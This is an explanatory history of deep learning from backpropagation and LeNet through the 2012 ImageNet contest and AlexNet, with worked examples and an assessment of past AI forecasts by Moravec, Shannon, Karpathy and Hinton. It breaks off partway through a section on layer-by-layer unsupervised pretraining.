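# The milestones of deep learning and the forecasts of AI progress drawn from them

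## Neural networks and AI forecasting before 2012

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, in which each layer computes new features from the previous layer's output. Few AI researchers worked on it in 2010, but by the end of the decade it was the main method of AI, and a few papers and test results from those years had become standard evidence in arguments about what AI would do next. Most of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with public data and a score for comparing systems.

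Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, writes in Communications of the ACM that interest in neural networks has come in three waves, beginning in the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s. He holds that the networks of the third wave have the same main design features as those of the second. Predictions of human-level AI also date from the 1950s, and their poor reputation has affected how people receive later ones.

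### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large formula made of simple parts called units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. Training changes the weights. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers between them are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what values their units should take.

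*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized backpropagation, the usual way to find good weights. Others had noticed the idea before, since it follows from the chain rule of calculus. In the paper's version, a unit with total input x has the output y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The error on an example is half the squared difference between the output y and the desired output d, summed over the output units. Training computes how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves that weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

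The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. In this example, the input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.4, the weight from there to the output unit is 0.5, and the right answer is 1. The hidden unit receives 0.4, which the curve turns into 0.599. The output unit receives 0.5 × 0.599 = 0.2995, which the curve turns into 0.574.

The backward pass starts from the gap between the output and the target, 0.574 − 1 = −0.426. The slope of the curve at the output is y(1 − y) = 0.245, so the error changes by −0.426 × 0.245 = −0.104 per unit of extra input to the output unit. That input grows by 0.599 per unit of the second weight, so the second weight's gradient is −0.104 × 0.599 = −0.062. With a step size of 1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.562. The first weight's gradient comes from carrying the −0.104 back through the connection. It is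 −0.104 × 0.5 (the old second weight) × 0.240 (the hidden unit's slope) × 1 (the input) = −0.0125, so the first weight rises to 0.4125. With both changes, the output is 0.584, slightly closer to 1. The same arithmetic works for a network with millions of weights, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

Rumelhart and colleagues were more interested in what the hidden units came to represent than in the arithmetic. They gave a network two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer". They trained it on 100 of these, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit had come to track a person's generation and another their branch of the family, though the input identified each person only by a separate unit. This is representation learning, in which a system learns features from data instead of people designing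 them. Rumelhart and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness that critics would hold against neural networks for the next twenty years. Training that reduces the error in small steps can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. They reported that this very rarely caused problems in practice.

### Convolution and LeNet

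An ordinary layer connects every unit to every pixel, which suits images badly. A network of that kind that has learned to detect a stroke in the top left corner knows nothing about the same stroke two pixels to the right, and has to learn it again from other examples. A convolutional network instead slides one small set of weights, a filter, across the whole image. Here is a 5 by 5 image, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, with a 3 by 3 filter that responds to vertical edges:

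```
   image           filter        result
0  0  0  1  1    -1  0  1       0  3  3
0  0  0  1  1    -1  0  1       0  3  3
0  0  0  1  1    -1  0  1       0  3  3
0  0  0  1  1
0  0  0  1  1
```

At each position, the network multiplies each of the nine filter weights by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. In the top left corner all the pixels are 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column lies over three bright pixels, and the sum is 3. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, each row of the result becomes 3 3 0, so the response moves with the edge without retraining.

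The filter has nine weights. A fully connected layer from the same 25 pixels to the same nine results would have 225, and the ratio grows quickly with image size. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a working network whose first layer slides six 5-by-5 filters over a 32-by-32-pixel image. The layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 weights, counting one constant per filter. Fewer weights need less storage and, more important at the time, fewer examples to learn them.

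LeNet-5 was the last in a line of networks that Yann LeCun's group at AT&T's Bell Labs developed from 1989 to 1998 to read handwritten characters. It alternates convolution with layers that average neighboring values, which blurs the exact position of a feature once the network has found it. It has about 345,000 connections and 60,000 weights, and training took two to three days on a single processor. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues assembled from US government data, it misread 0.95% of 10,000 test images, or 0.8% after the group added distorted copies of the training images to the training set. A simple linear classifier misread 12%. Banks used the network in a commercial check reader from NCR. The abstract of the LeNet-5 paper says it read several million checks a day, while the introduction says millions a month. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, quoted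 in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, says the system at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States.

LeCun and colleagues also argued that cheaper computers, larger collections of data and better learning methods were making it possible to rely more on learning and less on human design, and that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as training sets grew. The forecast was right, but fourteen years early if one dates its fulfilment to 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest in classifying photographs.

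### Why the field preferred other methods

Meanwhile, most researchers turned to other methods, partly because a newer one, the support vector machine, could nearly match the accuracy of the best LeNet-type networks. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, usually after mapping the data into a space of many more dimensions. In the results published with LeNet, versions of it misread between 0.8% and 1.4% of the same digits, against 0.7% for the best combination of LeNet-type networks, and LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of such figures at about 0.1 points. They called the result remarkable because the method has no built-in knowledge of images and would do as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The neural networks were still faster. A standard support vector machine needed about 14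 million multiplications and additions per digit, though a reduced version needed 650,000, only some 60% more than LeNet-5.

On handwritten digits, the benchmark where neural networks did best, support vector machines nearly equaled them and had a simpler theory. Training a support vector machine is a problem with a single optimum, whereas researchers feared that neural networks would get stuck in local minima, despite reassurances in 1986 and 1998. LeCun later told Communications of the ACM that experimental results, not theorems, eventually changed people's minds. Neural networks had little success beyond digits, because attempts on larger and more complex images went badly. Malik remembers a joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, the field's own conference. A few groups persisted, mostly with methods that learn from unlabeled data,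 including the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006.

Computer vision systems in the 2000s used features designed by people. A typical system applied a fixed procedure to turn the image into a list of numbers, then used a trained classifier, often a support vector machine, to sort the lists into categories. One popular procedure, SIFT, picks out distinctive points in an image, divides the area around each point into parts, and measures how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each part. The result is 128 numbers per point, according to *A Survey of Semantic Segmentation* (2016). Another procedure, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), takes similar measurements on a dense grid of cells and corrects them for local contrast. N. Dalal and B. Triggs proposed it in 2005, chiefly to detect pedestrians, and *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) describes it as the foundation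 of many later detectors.

Hand-designed features were good ideas, and computer vision progressed by finding more of them. Vision researchers of the time believed, with some justification according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), that a cleaner dataset or a slightly better feature mattered far more to accuracy than any learning algorithm. LeCun and colleagues had already pointed out in 1998 that a system built this way is only as good as its designer's features, and that the designer must start again with each new problem.

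### Ways of forecasting AI

Forecasters had a few methods for predicting AI progress. They often tried to predict the arrival of some version of what later surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The easiest way to forecast AI progress is to ask experts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces the earliest survey to 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first group had clearly been wrong by 1992, but the last group, which was the largest, looked right by 2022. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey before 2005, so for three decades the available expert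 opinion was what individual experts chose to say in public.

A second method is to plot the best score on a benchmark year by year and extend the line. It needs no theory, and it works as long as whatever drove past gains continues. It can fail when a new technique arrives, as it did in object detection on the PASCAL VOC benchmark, where systems must find and label objects of 20 kinds. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes slow progress from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing methods. Extending that line would have predicted more small gains. The paper's own system replaced hand-designed features with those of a convolutional network and scored 53.7%, compared with 35.1% for a system that examined the same image regions with SIFT features. Claude Shannon, the founder of information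 theory, had observed in 1963 that people extend the past in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they cannot foresee its sudden "mutations", in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces.

Hardware offers a steadier trend, since the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades. Turning that trend into an AI forecast requires a target amount of computing, which is usually based on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the fullest estimate in a book chapter he published online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). He reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).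 The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used past price trends to conclude that cheap machines would have this power in the 2020s.

The weak step seems to be scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, which assumes that the rest of the tissue does a similar amount of useful work for its size, but the forecast date hardly depends on it. Moravec's earlier estimate, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, scaled by number of neurons and was ten times lower, at 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years. A rough check supports the hardware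 half of the forecast. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* rates each of the two graphics cards used for AlexNet in 2012 at about 1.6 trillion operations per second, roughly a sixtieth of Moravec's later estimate of 100 trillion for the brain. At the same doubling rate, that gap would close in about nine years, in 2021.

The main dispute was over whether intelligence would arrive with the hardware. Shannon thought it would not, writing that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them into a brain. Moravec argued from the history of robotics that software follows once researchers have enough computing power to experiment with. Robotics researchers had been stuck with machines of about 1 MIPS through the 1970s and 1980s, and when their computers reached 100 MIPS in the 1990s, robots began to manage tasks they had failed at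 before, such as driving long distances fast. Moravec still allowed for a delay, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that machines running 100 trillion instructions per second would begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, decades after his date for the hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued along the same lines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he gave a higher figure for the brain, 10 quadrillion calculations per second, and an earlier date. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

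### The record of past forecasts

By the time deep learning took off, many people dismissed AI forecasts as always too optimistic. Muehlhauser investigated this claim for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions.

He found that the hype was real but belonged to one period, peaking between 1956 and 1973, when some founders of the field thought human-level AI might take a couple of decades. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an "explosion" of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Some of the most quoted examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty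 years machines could do any work a man can do, but he also discussed the jobs in which people would keep their economic advantage. Marvin Minsky's supposed promise of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, and Minsky denied having said it.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. According to Muehlhauser, the boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. By 1984, senior researchers were publicly warning of an "AI winter". The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three from between 1971 and 1992. Two are Moravec's, and all three extrapolate computing power to the level of the brain.

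Statistics on how AI forecasts err are usually based on that collection, which is narrow. Of its 65 forecasts, 46, or about 70%, come from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked with an institute whose co-founder belonged to the futurist circle. They might have found quite different predictions if they had spent their time among machine learning researchers. Muehlhauser declined to draw strong conclusions from the collection.

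The record therefore does not support the claim that AI forecasts were "always too optimistic". Five of its entries come from the group behind the reputation for hype, and Kruel's interviewees had made their forecasts only four or five years before Muehlhauser wrote, which left little time to test them. The early episode does show that eminent experts can be badly wrong about their own field, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of either early or late dates. It also shows that better judgment was available, since Shannon expected nothing spectacular from imitating nerve cells "within the next decade or two" but thought the work had a long-range future. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of reading in the 1960s, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40.

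Experts could also underestimate progress, as they did in computer vision before 2012. Malik writes that mainstream vision researchers, himself included, did not believe neural networks could compete with their hand-designed features. He told Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation, that convincing them would require results on the real-world datasets they used.

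## AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

In October 2012, a neural network produced the kind of result Malik had asked for, on the task of classifying photographs into a thousand categories. The network, AlexNet, won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate about ten percentage points below that of the best system with hand-designed features. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Hinton.

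### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began building the ImageNet dataset at Princeton in 2007, with little thought of neural networks. As a doctoral student she had built Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had seen that vision systems did better with larger and more varied training sets. She now wanted to cover all the kinds of objects that people commonly meet, which the vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated to number roughly 30,000. According to Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, she took her categories from WordNet, a database that organizes about 140,000 words by meaning. She removed verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth". That left about 22,000 countable things, from ambulance to zucchini, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea much too far.

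The pictures came from internet search engines, which limit the number of results per search. To get more, the team varied its searches, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. For the dog breed "whippet" it also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it repeated its searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Many of the results were wrong, so people had to check every image. Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates for this, until she and her student Jia Deng worked out that it would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut the time to two years.

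The workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition and marked the ones that matched. Some categories needed more votes than others, because fewer people can recognize a Burmese cat than a cat. The team had at least ten people vote on a sample from each category, then used their level of agreement to decide how many votes the other images needed. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. When the organizers checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Labeling mistakes could therefore account for only about 0.3 percentage points of a system's error rate, at a time when the best systems had error rates above 25%.

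### The contests of 2010 and 2011

The dataset attracted little notice in 2009, when a leading vision conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. To draw attention to it, Li and her colleagues started a yearly contest with 1,000 of its categories and about 1.2 million training images. They modeled the contest on PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Teams trained their systems on the labeled images and submitted guesses for at least 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers withheld.

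Each photograph has one official label even if it shows several things, so the contest allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images whose official label is not among the five guesses. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

Eleven teams entered in 2010, with error rates from 28.2% to 78.7%. The winner, a team led by the electronics company NEC, used SIFT and another hand-designed feature with a support vector machine. Only four teams entered in 2011. Xerox's European research center won with an error rate of 25.8%, again using hand-designed features and support vector machines. Li writes that she began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms and whether she had lost her bet.

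### DanNet

Neural networks were already winning other vision contests. Dan Ciresan and his colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, had written a fast program for training convolutional networks on graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips, which Nvidia and others made mainly for video games, do many simple calculations at once, as training a neural network requires. In the retrospective *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) puts the speed-up at a factor of 60.

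The resulting network, DanNet, won four contests in a row. Schmidhuber dates two of them to 2011 (reading Chinese handwriting in May and recognizing traffic signs in August) and two to 2012 (dividing images into regions and detecting signs of cancer in medical images). *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) places all four in 2011. In the traffic sign contest, DanNet had an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 1.16% for the average human participant and 1.69% for the next best program, from LeCun's team.

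Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum (CHM), attributes DanNet's small effect on the field to the size of the datasets. The traffic sign dataset had about 50,000 images in 43 classes (Stallkamp 2012). The ImageNet contest had some 23 times as many categories and 24 times as many training images. Traffic signs are also easier to classify, because their designers chose shapes and colors that drivers can tell apart at a glance. The 2012 ImageNet contest included 120 dog breeds, which are harder to distinguish. A vision researcher who already accepted that neural networks could read digits might well have seen recognizing traffic signs as a similar task.

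Schmidhuber holds that DanNet, not AlexNet, set off the revolution in computer vision. He is defending his own group's priority, but he has a good case from the dates that the evidence was there early. *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Ciresan, 2012), presented at a leading vision conference several months before the ImageNet contest, reported record results on a range of common benchmarks. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*, a textbook chapter from the middle of the decade, also dates the field's great breakthroughs from 2011. Anyone forecasting computer vision in the autumn of 2011 could have known that a convolutional network trained on GPUs had beaten both its rivals and people in a public contest. Nobody had yet shown that the method would work on a thousand categories of ordinary photographs.

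### How AlexNet works

Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had a GPU program for convolutional networks, which he had used on a much smaller set of images. He extended it to run on several GPUs, then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

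Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in a reprint of their 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a network of eight layers with weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. The input is an image 224 pixels square, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels, which gives a grid of 55 by 55 positions. After the first, second and fifth layers, max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighborhood. The final grid is 6 by 6, with 256 numbers at each position. The fully connected layers turn these 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers into 1,000 probabilities, one per category.

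Krizhevsky and his coauthors give the total as 60 million weights. The sizes of the layers show where they are:

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 × 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 |
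| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 4,096,000 |
| Total | | 60,954,656 |

The first fully connected layer holds 62% of the weights, and the five convolutional layers together hold less than 4%, but the convolutional layers do most of the computation. The first convolutional layer has about a thousandth as many weights as the first fully connected layer, but it applies each of them at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. It therefore performs about 105 million multiplications per image, compared with 38 million in the first fully connected layer. When the Toronto group removed any one of the middle layers, the network's first guess was wrong about 2 percentage points more often.

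Each of the two Nvidia GTX 580 cards had 512 processing units but only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each card. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, a filter receives only the outputs on its own card, which is why the table has 48 instead of the expected 96, and 192 instead of 384. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, in batches of 128, for a total of about 840,000 small updates to the weights.

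Training would have taken much longer with the S-shaped curve of 1986. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the curve's slope at every layer. That slope is at most 0.25, and it is only 0.007 for an input of 5. Even at the maximum slope, five layers multiply the signal by 0.25⁵, or about a thousandth. AlexNet used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute f(x) = max(0, x), so they output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Their slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal does not fade in this way. In a trial on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times as fast as one with a common S-shaped function.

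The main danger was overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images and does badly on new ones. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits. The network had 60 million weights, which left about a fifth of a bit for each. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

One technique Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to train AlexNet was data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training images. They reduced each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random patches of 224 by 224. With 32 × 32 positions for the patch, and a mirror image of each, they counted 2,048 versions of every photograph. They also varied the color and brightness to imitate changes in lighting. Because the copies of a photograph are very similar, they helped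 far less than 2,048 times as many photographs would have, but without the patches the researchers would have had to use a much smaller network.

The other remedy was dropout, a recent idea of Hinton's group. In each round of training, every unit in the first two fully connected layers has a 50% chance of having its output set to zero. A unit therefore can't rely on any particular other unit, and has to learn something useful in combination with many different ones. During testing all the units are on. A unit that received signals from about 2,048 others in training now receives them from 4,096, so the outputs are halved to keep the total about the same. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training rounds needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

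Schmidhuber disputes the importance of these techniques. He traces ReLUs to work by Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. He argues that only fast GPU code was essential, since DanNet won its contests without either technique. Those contests were much smaller, so DanNet's wins do not show that AlexNet could have done without them. But he is right that little of AlexNet's design was new. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s, apart from a thousandfold increase in weights.

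Anyone can now check the details in the original program. Code under the name AlexNet had long been online, but much of it was recreated from the paper. In 2020, Hsu asked Krizhevsky about releasing the original, which Google owned because it had bought the three researchers' company. After five years of negotiations, the Computer History Museum published the 2012 version in March 2025.

### The results

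AlexNet was tested on images from two ImageNet contests. The Toronto group ran most of its experiments on the 2010 test set, because only that year's labels were public. On those images, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time (the top-1 error), and its top five guesses were all wrong 17.0% of the time (the top-5 error). An early abstract by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) gives slightly worse figures for the same test, 39.7% and 18.9%. The best known comparison comes from the 2012 contest, where the group's entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

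| Test images | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 contest | Winner in 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2010 contest | Best published result before AlexNet | 25.7% |
| 2010 contest | AlexNet | 17.0% |
| 2012 contest | Runner-up, University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2012 contest | AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| 2012 contest | AlexNet, average of five networks | 16.4% |
| 2012 contest | AlexNet, average of seven, two with extra data | 15.3% |

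The figure of 15.3% is a little flattering. It averages the predictions of seven networks, two of which had pretraining, meaning that they first learned from another dataset, in this case a full ImageNet release with 15 million images. The fairer comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, since both entries used only the contest's own data and both averaged several classifiers. Even a single network, at 18.2%, would have won by 8 points. (That figure comes from validation images, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the two kinds of images gave results within 0.1 points of each other.)

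The gap was too large to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that, with 100,000 test images, the winning score was accurate to within about 0.4 points and the runner-up's to within 0.5, with 99.9% confidence. AlexNet also won the contest's other main task, which required systems to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Its error on that task was 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for a team from Oxford, although the organizers considered AlexNet's method for placing the boxes weaker than Oxford's.

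Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence that October. Many veteran vision researchers were unconvinced, according to Hsu, but LeCun stood up and called AlexNet a turning point in computer vision. Google bought the Toronto group's company within months for $44 million. Most of the field adopted convolutional networks over the next year or two, and the great majority of entries in the 2013 contest used them.

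In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", because larger networks and longer training had helped in their experiments so far. Results did improve, and the winning error in the contest fell to 6.7% by 2014. But the contest's training images did not change after 2012, so bigger datasets cannot explain that improvement. The group's own results also suggest that extra labeled images helped only modestly. A single network pretrained on about twelve times as many images had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one without the pretraining, and the pretrained network also had an extra layer. Researchers also did more than wait. In an epilogue added in 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the later gains to additional layers and many technical advances as well as to better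 hardware.

### How big a jump it was

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* is one of a series of case studies in which the research group AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in the history of technology. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The group compared the lowest error rates in the contest from 2010, 2011 and 2012, which were 28.2%, 25.8% and 16.4%. It found that AlexNet was a jump of 3, 4 or 6 years, depending on how one measures progress.

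The simplest measure is the error itself, which fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second fall would have taken 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead of the trend.

This measure treats a fall from 50% to 49% as equal to a fall from 2% to 1%, although the second halves the number of mistakes. Using the logarithm of the error corrects for that, because every halving then counts the same. A third choice is the inverse of the error, which is the number of images a system classifies per mistake. It rose from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012.

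| Measure of progress | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Ratio | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error, in halvings | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years, the threshold it was testing for. It acknowledges that the earlier trend was too short to have a clear shape, but the figures are even less reliable than that suggests, because they all depend on a 2.4-point difference between the 2010 and 2011 winners. If NEC's error rate in 2010 had been 27.0% instead of 28.2%, the jump in images per mistake would have equaled 12 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the conclusion would have been the opposite. The Xerox team's own error rate fell much faster, from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and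 at that rate AlexNet was only 0.2 to 1.5 years ahead.

The test also changed from year to year. The organizers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly to remove things that are hard to draw a box around, and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. They still consider the scores comparable because the contest stayed the same size. The Xerox team's error rose to 27.1% in 2012, which may mean that the new categories were harder. Using the 2010 test images throughout avoids this problem. The best errors on those images were 28.2%, then 25.7%, then 17.0% for AlexNet. The same arithmetic puts AlexNet between 2.5 and 4.8 years ahead, though there is still only one earlier step to compare it with.

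Two years of data are too few to estimate how many years of progress AlexNet skipped, but they are enough to show that something new had happened. Extending any of the three measures from the first two contests gives a forecast for 2012 of between 23.4% and 23.8% error. AlexNet's error was 7 points lower. The best of the other teams, using the methods then common, had an error of 26.2%, which was more than 2 points above the forecast and slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

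### Forecasts about understanding a scene

Naming the main object in a photograph takes far less than understanding what is happening in it. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later a coauthor of the organizers' paper on the contest, made this point in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), the same month that Krizhevsky spoke in Florence. It discusses a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. Pete Souza took the photograph in a locker room in Texas in 2010, according to *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024).

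To see why the picture is funny, a viewer has to recognize that some of the people are reflections in mirrors and that a foot on a scale raises the reading. The viewer also has to infer that the man cannot see the foot, that people worry about their weight, and that the onlookers are laughing because they know he is about to be confused. Karpathy argued that hardly any of this is in the pixels. It comes from knowledge about physics and people that nobody knew how to collect in a form a computer could use. Benchmarks such as ImageNet tested none of it, and he called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task ahead. He doubted that a learning algorithm with much more data from images, video and text would be enough, and thought a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

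Karpathy gave no date, so nobody can score the essay as a forecast, but parts of it can be compared with what happened. About ten years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a single model that accepts images and text and answers in text, trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents. As of late 2026, people routinely ask such models what is happening in a photograph. The essay's photograph of Obama is no longer a good test, because the web has many explanations of the joke, and a model may have seen them in training.

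Karpathy was right that the contest measured only a small part of vision, and that getting the right data would be a central problem. Later models seem to have learned much of the missing knowledge, such as how scales work and why people are embarrassed about their weight, from text, which AlexNet never used. His guess that AI would need a body looks wrong, and the approach he doubted is close to the one that worked. Readers may disagree about whether ten years counts as "really, really far away", but anyone who took the title to mean several decades was misled.

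Hinton made a more precise forecast two years later. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, reviewed in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), he said he would be disappointed if within five years nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". This was bold for the time. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014), published in *Science* that October, opens with the AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix joking that the state of the art in machine vision was a video of a robot making a sandwich. The robot manages to pick up a slice of bread, then drops it on the toaster.

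The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in late 2019. By then, research systems could write a sentence or a short paragraph about a brief clip, which meets the forecast only on a generous reading. Even GPT-4, as OpenAI described it in 2023, accepted images and text but not video. General models that could follow a long video and recount it became widely available in about 2024, so Hinton was right about the capability but roughly five years early. He had said only that he would be disappointed if the forecast failed, which leaves open how likely he thought success was.

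## Learning features without labels, 2006 to 2020

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labeled. Before 2012, many researchers who still worked on deep networks, including Hinton, expected progress to come mainly from data without labels. Labels cost money, while unlabeled pictures, recordings and text are almost unlimited, and small children learn to recognize many things before anyone names them. The prediction looked good in 2006, looked poor in 2012, and had come true for language by 2020.

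### Training one layer at a time

In 2006, networks with many fully connected layers, trained by backpropagation from random weights, usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) proposed training the layers one at a time on a task that needs no labels, then adjusting the whole network.

Their building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, with a connection between every visible and every hidden unit but none within a layer. A unit's total input, put through the S-shaped curve, gives the probability that the unit turns on. The weights work in both directions, so the hidden units can also produce a guess at the data. One round of training has four steps:

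1. Set the visible units to an image and compute the hidden units.
2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image.
3. Compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Multiply each visible unit by each hidden unit, once for the real image and once for the reconstruction, and change the weight between them in proportion to the difference.

Suppose a pixel is 1 and a hidden unit turns on with probability 0.8. In the reconstruction, the pixel is 0.6 and the hidden unit's probability is 0.7. The weight between them changes in proportion to 1 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38, so it rises, and the next reconstruction of the pixel will be closer to 1. Once the reconstructions resemble the data, the two products cancel out on average and the weights settle.

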